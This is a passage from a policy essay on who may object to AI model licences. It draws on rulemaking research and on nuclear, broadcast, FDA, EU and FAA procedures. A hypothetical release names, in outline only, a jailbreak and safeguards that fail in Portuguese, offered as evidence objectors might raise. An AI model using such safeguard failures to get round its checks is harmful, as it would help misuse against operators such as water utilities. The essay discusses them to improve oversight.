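*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 to test which commenters influenced the final rules. Only business commenters had an important influence, and it grew as the business share of comments rose. The paper concluded that comment procedures had not made agency decisions as democratic as some theorists suggested. In a companion article covering 40 rules, Susan Webb Yackee had human coders read the comments and the proposed and final versions of each rule, then record what commenters had asked for and how far the agency had changed the rule.

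Wagner and colleagues found a larger imbalance in 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. They chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting capture, so any imbalance there would more likely come from the procedure than from compliant staff.

| Measure | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average informal contacts per rule before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Average comments per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
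| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

Of the significant changes made after the comment period, 83% weakened the rule. Wagner and colleagues assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry, because the EPA did not usually name the commenters. They could not consistently separate large changes from small ones, and their coders often disagreed on some measures. The figures on contacts and comments are therefore more reliable than those on influence.

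The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* argues that court enforcement builds in a bias towards regulated firms, because courts expect agencies to answer detailed comments and those firms write most of them. If so, giving outsiders a stronger right to a response could increase inequality among outsiders.

Money also matters among businesses. The draft paper *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) uses 264,709 comments on rules made under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law. Wealthier organisations commented more often, and agencies were more likely to repeat their wording in the explanations published with final rules. The researchers attribute much of this advantage to legal and technical expertise. Campaign donations and total lobbying spending explained little of it. Organisations with more members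 were no more successful.

Private meetings may be worth even more to firms than comments. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, measured how firms' share prices moved in the hours after the Federal Reserve announced Dodd-Frank rules. Meetings and comments were both associated with unusual gains, together worth tens of billions of dollars, and the gains were larger for meetings. Share prices don't show what was said in a meeting, but the result gives reason to doubt that closing the public route would reduce corporate influence.

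Other studies are more encouraging. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects, though less often when commenters wanted a substantive change than when they only wanted clearer wording. In a study of 36 transport rules, Yackee found that business influenced some of them but did not dominate. State and local officials had also commented, and she suggests that their information helped protect the agency against capture. Research by Maraam Dwidar, reported in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies responded especially to coalitions that brought together different kinds of organisation. Carpenter and colleagues add that better-funded coalitions appear to do better here too.

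### How far this evidence applies to licences

A firm's influence may improve a rule, as when it persuades the EPA to drop an unworkable requirement. These studies mostly measure whose requests an agency granted, so they provide little evidence of whether the agency decided well. They are also observational, as Yackee acknowledges, so they cannot easily establish cause. For example, a firm might comment more on rules it expects the agency to change.

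The firms in these studies often wanted the same thing, a less demanding rule. In a licensing case, one firm wants approval and its competitors may want a refusal. So a finding that business has more influence than public interest groups can't predict which of two AI developers would prevail.

Carpenter and colleagues describe a dispute over debit card fees that is closer to a contest between AI developers. Dodd-Frank exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets from a limit on these fees. Small banks feared that the limit would become the market norm anyway, so they asked the Federal Reserve to require card networks to set separate rates for exempt banks. Fed officials met individually with Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo but not with any small bank, and they did not adopt the request. The researchers suggest lobbying by large banks as one possible explanation. This is only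 one case, but a small AI company could easily end up in the same position.

The difficulty of taking part in rulemaking probably carries over to licensing. An outsider must learn that a proceeding exists, understand it and produce evidence that specialists will take seriously. Producing that evidence may be harder in a licensing case, because few people outside the applicant can test an unreleased model. The research gives much less guidance on how outsiders would behave in a thirty-day review.

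### Positions on AI licensing

De Mooy accepts review before release but warns that, without disclosure, a system built on White House discretion could become permanent with no input from developers, researchers, civil society or the public.

The Trump administration, by contrast, has chosen to classify its tests and withhold the review framework. Classifying the tests is easier to defend than withholding the framework, because test methods can reveal how to attack something, while a timetable or a list of possible outcomes usually cannot.

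Other critics object to licensing itself because they expect it to protect incumbents. The conservative group Americans for Prosperity made this case in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*, a response to the OpenAI chief executive's Senate testimony in 2023. It argued that OpenAI could afford to comply, while a start-up might avoid growing large enough to need a licence. It also feared political favouritism, and asked whether a conservative search engine would get a licence for its chatbot.

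Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, reached a similar conclusion from running a licensing system. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he wrote that broadcast licences were meant to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but that industry pressure had eroded those duties. He therefore rejects licensing for AI but strongly supports participation. He prefers standards for all AI providers, developed by government, industry and civil society under a new federal agency.

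Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough. Under his proposal, developers could choose oversight by competing private bodies that the government authorises. In return, they would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

The incumbency objection is persuasive where a licence costs every developer roughly the same, since a large firm can spread the expense over more sales. Exempting small developers helps, but Ball points out that today's frontier soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover smaller firms too. Public participation would let those firms argue against such a threshold, though they might lack the staff to do so, and the Dodd-Frank evidence suggests that the largest developers would write the most effective comments.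 Even so, a public process would be better for small developers than the federal framework, on which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented privately.

### General standards, individual licences or both

An authority can invite outsiders to help set general standards, to give evidence on individual applications, or to do both. Broad participation works better for general standards, because no applicant is waiting for a decision and the authority can discuss tests and thresholds without revealing one company's secrets. A company that argues for a strict standard will usually have to meet it too, which discourages some opportunistic demands, though a rich incumbent may accept the cost to burden smaller firms.

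Standards cannot cover everything, because a model may have a flaw that nobody anticipated. But full hearings on every release would be unworkable, since, as Ball notes, developers already update their models almost weekly. A sensible approach is to debate the standards openly, then accept outside evidence on a particular model only if it bears on whether the model meets them or if it reveals a danger the standards don't cover.

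A thirty-day review is long enough for a short written procedure. The authority could take evidence for ten days, give the developer five to reply and use the other fifteen to run tests and write its reasons. That would not allow time for a contested hearing or an ordinary court appeal before release. Most outsiders would have no access to the model, so the useful evidence would come mainly from early testers and from people who know of failures common to many models. The authority could collect reports of such failures all year round. It would still need a way to receive new evidence after release, when many more people can test the model, as Amazon did with Fable 5.

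A decision that takes years, such as whether to permit a large power plant, can accommodate stronger participation rights. A two-month hearing adds little to the total time, and a mistake may be hard to reverse once the plant is running. An AI model would be obsolete before the authority decided on the same timetable, so the delay would amount to a refusal. Long proceedings also favour participants who can pay experts throughout. Carpenter and colleagues suggest subsidising legal and technical help for poorer organisations, which would matter more in a proceeding of several years than in one that accepts a single written submission.

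## Who may object: the rules in nuclear and broadcast licensing

US nuclear law lets outsiders intervene in a licensing case as full parties, but they must first show a personal stake in the decision and identify a specific fault in the application, with support for the claim. Broadcasting law has taken a broader view of who has a stake. In both fields, regulators and courts have had to decide whether competitors may object.

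### From public notice to court

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, fuel plants and radioactive waste sites. After accepting an application for review, it publishes a notice inviting requests for a hearing. Under Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "any person whose interest may be affected by the proceeding" has a right to a hearing and to take part as a party. The regulator may still set conditions on participation, which a federal appeals court confirmed when it upheld the refusal of a petition to intervene (*BPI v. Atomic Energy Comm'n*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1974).

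The conditions are in 10 CFR 2.309, which eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability* reproduces as it stood in July 2026. In most cases a petitioner has at least 60 days from the notice to file a request containing all its contentions. The applicant and the NRC's staff then have 25 days to answer, the petitioner has seven days to reply, and the judges have 45 days to rule on the request. Those periods add up to 137 days, or about four and a half months, before anyone has heard evidence. For hearing opportunities announced since 3 December 2026, a new rule gives the judges less time.

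The judges usually sit as an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, typically one lawyer and two technical experts. They admit a petitioner who has standing and at least one acceptable contention. The board then takes evidence, mostly in writing, on only the admitted contentions, while the staff review the whole application. In reactor cases, it switches to a more formal procedure if the dispute depends on an eyewitness's credibility or someone's motives. Its decision takes effect immediately by default, even if a party appeals, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026).

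A losing party can ask the commissioners who head the agency to review the decision, and can then go to a federal court of appeals. Party status became more important in 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *NRC v. Texas* that neither the state of Texas nor Fasken, a Texas land and oil company, could challenge the licence for a nuclear waste store, because neither had become a party. Texas had only sent comments, and the NRC had turned down Fasken's petition to intervene.

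A rejected petitioner can ask a court to review the rejection. Environmental groups did so over a planned spent-fuel storage site in New Mexico and lost in August 2024, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2024) reports. They had filed the case in 2020, so the dispute over whether they could take part lasted about four years.

### Proving an affected interest

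A petitioner must describe its property, financial or other interest and explain how the decision might affect that interest. The NRC usually follows the courts and looks for a concrete injury that the decision would cause and that a different decision would prevent.

In cases on building or operating a power reactor, NRC judges presume that anyone who lives or regularly spends time within 50 miles of it has standing. The presumption comes from the agency's past decisions, not from the text of section 2.309. The reasoning is that a serious accident could spread radiation that far, so residents don't have to prove how the radiation would reach them. A campaign group can base its standing on a member who lives within that distance. At less hazardous sites, petitioners must show that the site could plausibly harm them where they are.

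A state, local government or federally recognised tribe doesn't have to prove standing if the reactor is within its boundaries, though it still needs an acceptable contention.

The rules also give a board discretion to admit people who have useful knowledge but no personal stake. The board weighs how much such a person would help develop a sound record against the risk that they would broaden the issues or cause delay. It can admit them only if someone else has already established standing and had a contention admitted, so an expert who lives 300 miles away can only join a hearing that someone else has started.

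### A contention that passes and one that fails

For an ordinary licence application, section 2.309(f) requires the petitioner to:

- state the specific issue of law or fact
- explain briefly the basis for raising it
- show that it is within the scope of the proceeding
- show that it is material to a finding the NRC must make
- give the facts or expert opinions that support it, with sources
- show a genuine dispute with the applicant, by citing the disputed parts of the application or naming what the application leaves out.

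According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the new rule also requires the petitioner to identify the legal requirement at stake and to say whether the contention is one of adequacy (the application covers the subject badly) or omission (it doesn't cover it at all).

Suppose a company wants to build a reactor beside a river, and a petitioner who lives 20 miles away files this contention:

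> The flood analysis in section 2.4 of the safety report is inadequate. It puts the highest credible flood at 12 metres, using river records that end in 1990. NRC design criteria require the design to allow for the most severe floods reported in the area, with a margin. In 2019 the river reached 12.6 metres at a gauge beside the site. The gauge data are attached, with a statement from a hydrologist who concludes that such a flood would put the emergency generators under water.

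A board would probably admit this contention, because the petitioner has cited the page in dispute, a legal requirement, a fact and an expert, and has explained why the error matters for safety. The petitioner doesn't have to prove at this stage that the generators would flood, because the hearing would decide that.

Another neighbour files this one:

> The site floods, and climate change is making floods worse. The company has cut corners before. Nobody should build a reactor there until independent scientists have studied the risk properly.

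A board would reject the neighbour's contention because it cites no part of the application, includes no evidence and identifies no requirement that the company has failed to meet. The neighbour may still be right about the river. The first petitioner's main advantage was a hydrologist's help, which has to be paid for, so the test favours people with money. Carpenter and colleagues found the same pattern in financial rulemaking.

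If a petitioner argues that the NRC's flood standard is too weak, the board will normally refuse to consider the contention, even if it is well supported, because the place to challenge a general standard is a rulemaking.

The test was once easier to meet. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper, hearings grew longer in the years after a reactor accident, apparently the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the agency responded by requiring objectors to provide supporting facts and show a genuine dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, challenged the stricter rule in court and lost in 1990.

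### Competitors and listeners

Envirocare ran the first commercial site in the United States licensed to take certain radioactive waste from other locations. In the late 1990s the NRC let two other companies, International Uranium and Quivira Mining, enter the same business. Envirocare asked for a hearing in both cases, complaining that the NRC had not held the newcomers to the standards it had imposed on Envirocare.

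The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused Envirocare a hearing on the licence of a competitor, Quivira, whose site was some 500 miles from Envirocare's. It accepted that Envirocare might lose business but ruled that a purely competitive interest, unrelated to any radiological harm to the company itself, did not entitle it to a hearing. The D.C. Circuit upheld the NRC in *Envirocare of Utah, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1999). Judge Randolph reasoned that Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act to increase private competition, and that letting licence holders demand hearings against new entrants would reduce it. He also accepted the NRC's concern that competitors would use hearings to delay one another and divert its staff from safety.

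The ruling denied Envirocare party status even though it was well placed to notice if the NRC had been too lenient with Quivira, a drawback the court did not discuss. Envirocare's complaint was about safety standards, which it understood better than most outsiders because it had just been through the same process. The court pointed out that a competitor could still petition the agency in writing or file a brief in somebody else's hearing. Neither would have made Envirocare a party, and the second depends on another objector getting a hearing first.

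The Supreme Court had treated a competitor more generously in *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had licensed a newspaper in Dubuque, Iowa, to open a radio station. The Sanders brothers, who ran a station across the Mississippi, argued that the area could not support both. They lost because the Court held that the FCC did not have to protect an existing station from competition. But the Court also held that they had been entitled to appeal. Congress had allowed appeals by anyone whose interests a licence adversely affected, and it might have thought that only a rival facing financial loss would have enough reason to point out the FCC's legal errors.

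*Sanders Brothers* and *Envirocare* are compatible because the first is about appealing to a court and the second is about getting a hearing before the agency. Even after *Sanders Brothers*, as the D.C. Circuit noted, the FCC did not accept economic injury alone as grounds for a hearing on a competitor's application. The cases still suggest different policies. In 1940 the Supreme Court treated a rival's self-interest as a reason to expect useful scrutiny, while in 1999 the D.C. Circuit treated it as a reason to expect abuse. It is reasonable to expect both from rival AI developers.

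Listeners gained standing to contest broadcast licences in 1966, in *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC*. The church and local residents opposed the licence renewal of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. They accused it of discriminating against Black viewers, who made up a large part of its audience, and of keeping civil rights views off the air. The FCC denied them standing because they had suffered no economic loss or electrical interference, and renewed the licence for a year without a hearing. The appeals court reversed the decision. Judge Warren Burger wrote that the FCC could not protect listeners' interests on its own, and that responsible representatives of the audience must be able to take part.

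He let the FCC choose among community groups and limit their number rather than admit every viewer, and he expected the cost of taking part to deter many others. The FCC held a hearing and renewed the licence again, but in 1969 the same court overturned that renewal too. WLBT's owner eventually lost the station. The listeners had shown the FCC a problem that no competitor had a commercial reason to raise.

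An AI licensing law should specify whether competitors may object. In *Envirocare*, Judge Randolph upheld the NRC's reading of section 189a largely because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Envirocare* still governs section 189a, but an AI authority that excluded competitors under equally vague wording would have to persuade a court that its reading was the best one.

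### How long hearings take and what they change

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that earlier hearings often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In its March 2026 proposal, the NRC also said that boards had sometimes substantially exceeded its non-binding milestones. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that proceedings have generally run well beyond 12 to 18 months. These are general statements rather than averages, and the NRC made its statements while arguing for shorter hearings.

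A long hearing doesn't always delay a licence. If the staff need 18 months to review a design, a 12-month hearing held at the same time adds legal costs but no delay. But under the old rules, the board generally began taking evidence only after the staff had finished, so the hearing could delay the licence even when the staff had no remaining concerns.

Construction delays are separate from hearing delays and often much longer. The NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012. The owners planned to start them in 2016 and 2017, but the reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024. A licensing hearing can't explain this seven-year delay, because it built up after the licence was issued. The NRC expects its changes to save the public, industry and government a combined $51.7 million over five years, which is very little compared with Vogtle's cost of more than $30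 billion.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how often hearings change a licence. Outright refusals are rare. In January 1984 a board refused to let the Byron plant in Illinois operate because it lacked confidence in the quality checks on construction. After more inspections and another hearing, the board approved the plant later that year.

Counting refusals would understate what objectors achieve. If a petitioner points out that an application lacks a required analysis, the applicant can supply it, and the board will then dismiss the contention as moot. The records would show a failed objection, even though it improved the application. But applicants also spend money answering contentions that improve nothing, and nobody appears to have counted those either.

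### The hearing reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress and the president have both pressed the NRC to move faster. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 directed it to finish hearings on certain reactor applications within two years of accepting them for review. In May 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14300 set an 18-month limit for a final decision on any new reactor and directed the agency to streamline its hearings. That November the NRC rescinded some of its procedural rules with immediate effect (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice*, 2025).

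The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then changed its mandatory hearings, which Section 189a requires for some reactor applications even if nobody objects. These hearings used to check whether the staff's finished review was sufficient. The Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the rules from 15 May. A policy statement followed in June and, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), emphasises early public participation.

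The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* (2026) that the hearing now takes place 30 days after the NRC accepts an application, before any safety review exists, and that a staff member runs it and makes no findings. An early hearing can still help the staff decide what to examine, but it can't establish whether they examined it properly. The June changes do not apply to contested hearings, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026). An outsider who wants independent judges to examine a safety issue therefore needs an admissible contention more than before.

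The NRC published its rule on contested hearings on 3 November 2026. The main changes are:

- **Earlier start.** A board begins taking evidence as soon as practicable after admitting a contention, without waiting for the staff to finish.
- **Three tracks.** National Law Review reports that the NRC expects complex and mid-sized cases to take about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest under six.
- **A completion date.** Each hearing notice gives one. Anyone who raises a new issue after that date must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record.
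- **Less disclosure.** The staff no longer compile a hearing file of relevant documents for the parties.

The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) gives limits of 18, 12 and six months for the three tracks. The first two match the application review schedules, so they are probably not the expected length of the hearings. The article also quotes the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, who said a contested hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that determines how long the whole process takes.

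Starting hearings earlier should remove most of the delay they cause, but objectors must then argue their first contentions before they can read the staff's conclusions. They can file again if the review reveals something materially different, but they must do so promptly, which is harder for a volunteer group than for a company with lawyers on retainer. In response to some concerns of this kind, the NRC dropped a plan to bar non-lawyers from representing organisations and another to make petitioners argue the merits of a contention before the board had admitted it. The standing test is unchanged. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the March proposal, describes the proposal as a real improvement at first glance but adds that the results would depend on how the NRC carried it out. The first cases under the new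 rule will probably begin in 2027, so claims about its effects are still forecasts.

### A model whose harms have no location

Some proposals for AI licensing already use the NRC as a model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws on the NRC and the US aviation and drug regulators, but warns that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. The NRC's 60-day notice period supports this warning, since it is twice as long as the whole review under Executive Order 14409. Shorter periods are possible, however. Under the NRC's rules in July 2026, objectors had only 20 days to contest a licence transfer.

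The standing test suits AI even less well. A reactor accident mainly harms people nearby, so distance from the reactor is a fair guide to who has a stake. But criminals could use a model in one country to attack a hospital in another, and nobody can say beforehand which hospital. Almost nobody could meet a test that requires a harm distinguishing the objector from everyone else, but everybody could meet one that accepts a small share of a worldwide risk.

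An authority could look for a connection other than location. If the applicant's own tests show that the model can break into a particular industrial control system, the companies that use that system have a more specific interest than the general public. Alternatively, the authority could follow the NRC's rules on nuclear imports and exports. As FindLaw reproduces them, these require a petitioner to explain why a hearing would be in the public interest and how it would help the Commission decide. This approach suits AI better because it depends on what petitioners can contribute rather than where they live.

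The contention test transfers more easily, provided that petitioners can read the applicant's safety report, at least in redacted form, because they have to cite the part of the application they dispute. The NRC has a procedure for giving potential parties access to some sensitive documents. Outsiders could not write an acceptable contention about a review under the August framework, because they don't know what the developer has to show.

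Contentions of omission would be especially useful when a report is published. Suppose a licensing rule requires tests of a model's safeguards in every language the developer supports, and the report covers only English. Anyone who reads the report could point out the missing tests without using the model. But an objector would probably need access to the model, or to one like it, to show that the English tests were inadequate.

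Under the nuclear tests, the reasoning in *Envirocare* would have prevented Amazon from getting a hearing on its warning about Fable 5 by pointing to lost sales, but Amazon might have qualified as a company with its own systems to defend. Amazon's finding was specific and came with test results, so it could well have met the requirement for supporting facts. Anthropic would have answered that other public models could do the same things, and the board would have had to decide whether that made the finding immaterial.

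### Four rules applied to one release

Imagine that a developer called Norvane applies for a licence to release a model to the public. Its published safety report says that the model can find flaws in a control system used by water companies, and that its safeguards block such requests. Four outsiders want to object:

- A rival developer has found a jailbreak that works on its own model and probably on Norvane's. It would also profit from a delay.
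- A water company uses the control system. It can't test the model, but it knows that many sites have not installed the latest security fixes.
- An independent researcher with early access has found that the safeguards fail in Portuguese.
- A campaign group has 40,000 signatures against releasing any more powerful models.

The table shows who could object under each of four rules. The last rule restricts only rivals, so the table assumes everyone else may object freely.

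| Rule | Rival | Water company | Researcher | Campaign group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may object | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only those specifically affected | Only if lost business counts | Yes | No | Only through an affected member |
| Accredited organisations | Only if companies can be accredited | Through its trade association | Only with an accredited sponsor | If accredited |
| Rivals only on safety grounds | On the jailbreak, not on lost sales | Yes | Yes | Yes |

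If anyone may object, the authority gets all the evidence, along with a lot it can't use. A contention test would screen out most of the unusable material. The researcher's result would pass, but the campaign group's petition would fail because it identifies no fault in Norvane's application. Officials would still have to sort the objections within a thirty-day review, but they could reject thousands of identical letters with one answer.

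Limiting objections to people whom the release specifically affects would reduce the number of objectors, but it would exclude the researcher, who has the best evidence in the case. The water company could object, though it could say little about whether the safeguards work. This rule makes more sense for deciding who may appeal, because the water company is the one that would suffer if the authority decided wrongly.

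Accreditation is the approach closest to the *United Church of Christ* ruling, which let the FCC choose responsible representatives. The authority could vet organisations in advance, so vetting would not delay a review, and it could clear their staff to read confidential test results. But the authority would be choosing its own critics and might prefer polite ones, and new groups or individual researchers could struggle to find a sponsor in time. Published criteria and a right to appeal a refusal would reduce that risk.

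Admitting rivals only on safety grounds would let the authority hear about the jailbreak while ignoring the complaint about sales. This is the best of the four rules for rivals, and the authority could still apply any of the others to everyone else. But a rival can present almost any commercial grievance as a safety concern, and Envirocare's complaint about lenient standards could have passed as one. The authority would therefore have to judge the rival's evidence as well as its stated grounds. In Norvane's case, that means asking for the exact prompts and running them on Norvane's model, since the rival has shown only that they work on its own model.

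## How outsiders are heard without a trial-type hearing

A nuclear licensing hearing gives outsiders a panel of judges, a formal record and a way to appeal to the courts, but it can take a year. Other authorities hear outsiders faster and more cheaply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts some drug applications before a public meeting of outside experts. The European Union publishes a scientific opinion on each genetically modified food and gives the public 30 days to comment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft mostly in private, but usually asks for comments when it writes a special rule for an unusual design.

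| | FDA advisory committee | EU approval of modified food | FAA certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders see | Summaries of the evidence from the FDA and the company | The application without its confidential parts, then the scientific opinion | The proposed rule for an unusual feature, or the proposed repair, but little test data |
| When they see it | At least two business days before the meeting | Early in the assessment, and again when it ends | Usually before the rule takes effect |
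| Must the authority answer? | No | No, but it must explain any departure from the scientific opinion | It answers the main comments in the final rule |
| Do comments change decisions? | The FDA usually follows the experts' vote; the effect of public speakers is unclear | No systematic evidence that they do | They have changed details |

### A public meeting about a drug

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees. It publishes a request for nominations and appoints most members for up to four years, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office. The health secretary and the FDA commissioner can also appoint members directly and can remove them. For a single meeting, the agency can add temporary members who know the disease in question. The two committees that review opioids each have 11 core voting seats, including one for a consumer representative.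 Each may also have a non-voting industry member, who is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules. In April 2025 the commissioner announced that the FDA would remove industry representatives wherever the law allowed.

Before each meeting, members disclose any investments, grants or contracts linked to the topic, including those of their spouses and dependent children. If staff find a conflict, they exclude the member or, if the agency needs the member's expertise, grant a waiver. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* normally requires the FDA to publish each waiver, with its reasons, at least 15 days before the meeting. For 17 opioid meetings between 2018 and 2025, GAO counted 15 exclusions and one financial waiver. It also counted seven cases in which the FDA let members take part despite relationships that might make them look biased. The FDA does not publish those permissions. It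 had also still not issued guidance on judging financial conflicts, more than 13 years after a law required it to do so.

These checks mostly cover a member's own finances. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* notes that patient and consumer members are more likely to have indirect ties, through advocacy groups that take industry money. It cites an estimate that 68% of patient advocacy organisations receive donations from drug, device or biotechnology companies.

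The FDA tells the company about the meeting roughly 55 business days ahead, and both then prepare briefing papers. Committee members receive the papers in full. The public receives an edited version at least two full business days before the meeting, under the FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008). This version normally includes summaries of safety and effectiveness data, trial protocols and statistical analyses, but not raw data or manufacturing methods. Public Citizen's *Comments at the FDA's Public Meeting* asks for five to seven business days. Two days may be enough for a specialist who already knows the trial, but a patient group that needs to find a statistician will struggle.

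At the advisory committee meeting, the public gets at least an hour to speak, unless the speakers finish sooner. FDA (2013) says this session is open to anyone except the company whose product is under review, so competitors may speak. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conduct of a hearing before an advisory committee* makes the hearing informal, with no rules of evidence, and lets participants rebut one another. The committee hears any confidential data in a closed session.

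The FDA usually asks the committee to vote on specific questions, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Members all answer the same question and then explain their votes, which can reveal a lot of doubt that a yes or no would hide. The vote is advisory, and the FDA makes the decision and has no duty to answer each speaker.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) compared committee votes with the FDA's actions for 376 meetings held from 2008 to 2015. According to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, 271 of the meetings concerned new products, 78 new uses of existing products and 27 safety measures. The FDA departed from its advisers' recommendation in 22% of cases, and in three-quarters of those it was stricter than they were.

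*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) studied 409 advisory committee meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes that could be compared with the FDA's decision, 262 (88%) matched it. When the FDA disagreed, it was usually more lenient than the committee. By November 2022 it had approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that committees had voted against and all but five of the 147 they had supported.

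Much of the apparent conflict between studies over whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers comes from timing. One year after the votes in Daval and colleagues' sample, the FDA had not approved 22 new drugs that committees had supported, and had approved eight that they had opposed. At that point the FDA was stricter than the committees in most disagreements, as Zhang and colleagues had found. Over the following years it approved more drugs from both groups, sometimes after new evidence, and rarely asked the advisers again.

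A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the committees influence the FDA. Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may persuade the agency, they may predict what it would have done anyway, or the agency may have organised the panel to get the answer it wanted. The public speakers' influence is even less clear. Zhang and colleagues found no association between their statements and disagreement between the FDA and a committee, but that doesn't show whether the speakers had swayed the committee.

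The FDA also largely decides whether to hold a meeting. The number of drug meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. The investment bank Jefferies counted only seven across all the agency's product decisions in 2025, and found that the FDA went against the vote after three of them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend. That September, the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, called meetings on individual drugs redundant, though he later appeared to back away from this view.

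FDA drug panels resumed meeting on 30 April 2026 after a nine-month gap. The panel voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca cancer drug and 7–1 in favour of another (McKenzie, *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*). In July a panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective, according to Fidler (2026), *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. In September another panel backed Grail's multicancer detection test (Kelly, 2026, *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing*). A week later the agency began a national drive to recruit scientific members and consumer representatives (FDA, 2026).

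In the summer of 2025 the FDA also held "expert panels" on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy. Critics called them one-sided. FDA officials told GAO that the transparency law for advisory committees does not apply to these panels. An AI authority with the same freedom could consult its official advisers only when it expected them to agree, and otherwise pick a friendlier group.

### The scientific opinion and the political decision in the EU

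A company that wants to sell a genetically modified food in the EU applies through a national authority, which passes the application to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Regulation 1829/2003 gives EFSA a target of six months to assess it, but time spent waiting for more data that EFSA has requested doesn't count, so an assessment can take years. For applications made since March 2021, EFSA publishes the company's studies near the start, without the confidential parts, and asks whether anyone knows of other relevant data.

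EFSA then publishes its opinion, and the public has 30 days to send comments to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission has three months from receiving the opinion to draft a decision. It may weigh other legitimate factors as well as the science, but it must explain any departure from EFSA's opinion. National representatives vote on the draft. They have regularly failed to reach the required majority for or against, which leaves the decision to the Commission.

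The 30-day comments come too late to be of much use. EFSA has already reached its conclusions, so a commenter must persuade either the scientists to reopen their work or the Commission to overrule them. The Commission need not reply to each comment, and it has generally authorised foods that EFSA found safe. National authorities have a better opportunity, because EFSA consults them during the assessment and publishes replies to their comments. The newer consultation on the company's studies gives the public a similarly early chance to supply evidence.

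One benefit of separating science from politics is that someone who opposes modified crops on ethical grounds can say so to the Commission without having to claim that the food is poisonous. In a procedure that considers only safety, people with other objections have a reason to disguise them as safety concerns.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

A manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, before it can sell the aircraft for ordinary use. FAA engineers check the design against published standards, helped a lot by company employees authorised to act for the agency. Outsiders don't see most of the test reports or the discussions about how the company will prove compliance. The data are commercially valuable, and the public already had a chance to comment on the general standards when the FAA wrote them.

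That second justification fails if a design has a feature that the FAA did not foresee when it wrote the standards. It then writes a special condition, an extra safety rule for that design, and normally publishes a proposal for comment. The FAA can skip this step if waiting would significantly delay the certificate or delivery of the aircraft, or if it has already taken comments on a very similar condition. In those cases it invites comments when it issues the final version.

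The lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787 show both the value and the limits of this procedure. When the FAA proposed special conditions for them in 2007, a pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, asked that the crew be able to apply an extinguishing agent to a battery fire. The FAA answered that other means of controlling a fire were adequate. In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston, and regulators grounded the fleet after a second battery incident. The union's proposal might not have prevented either incident, but the union had identified a serious hazard more than five years earlier.

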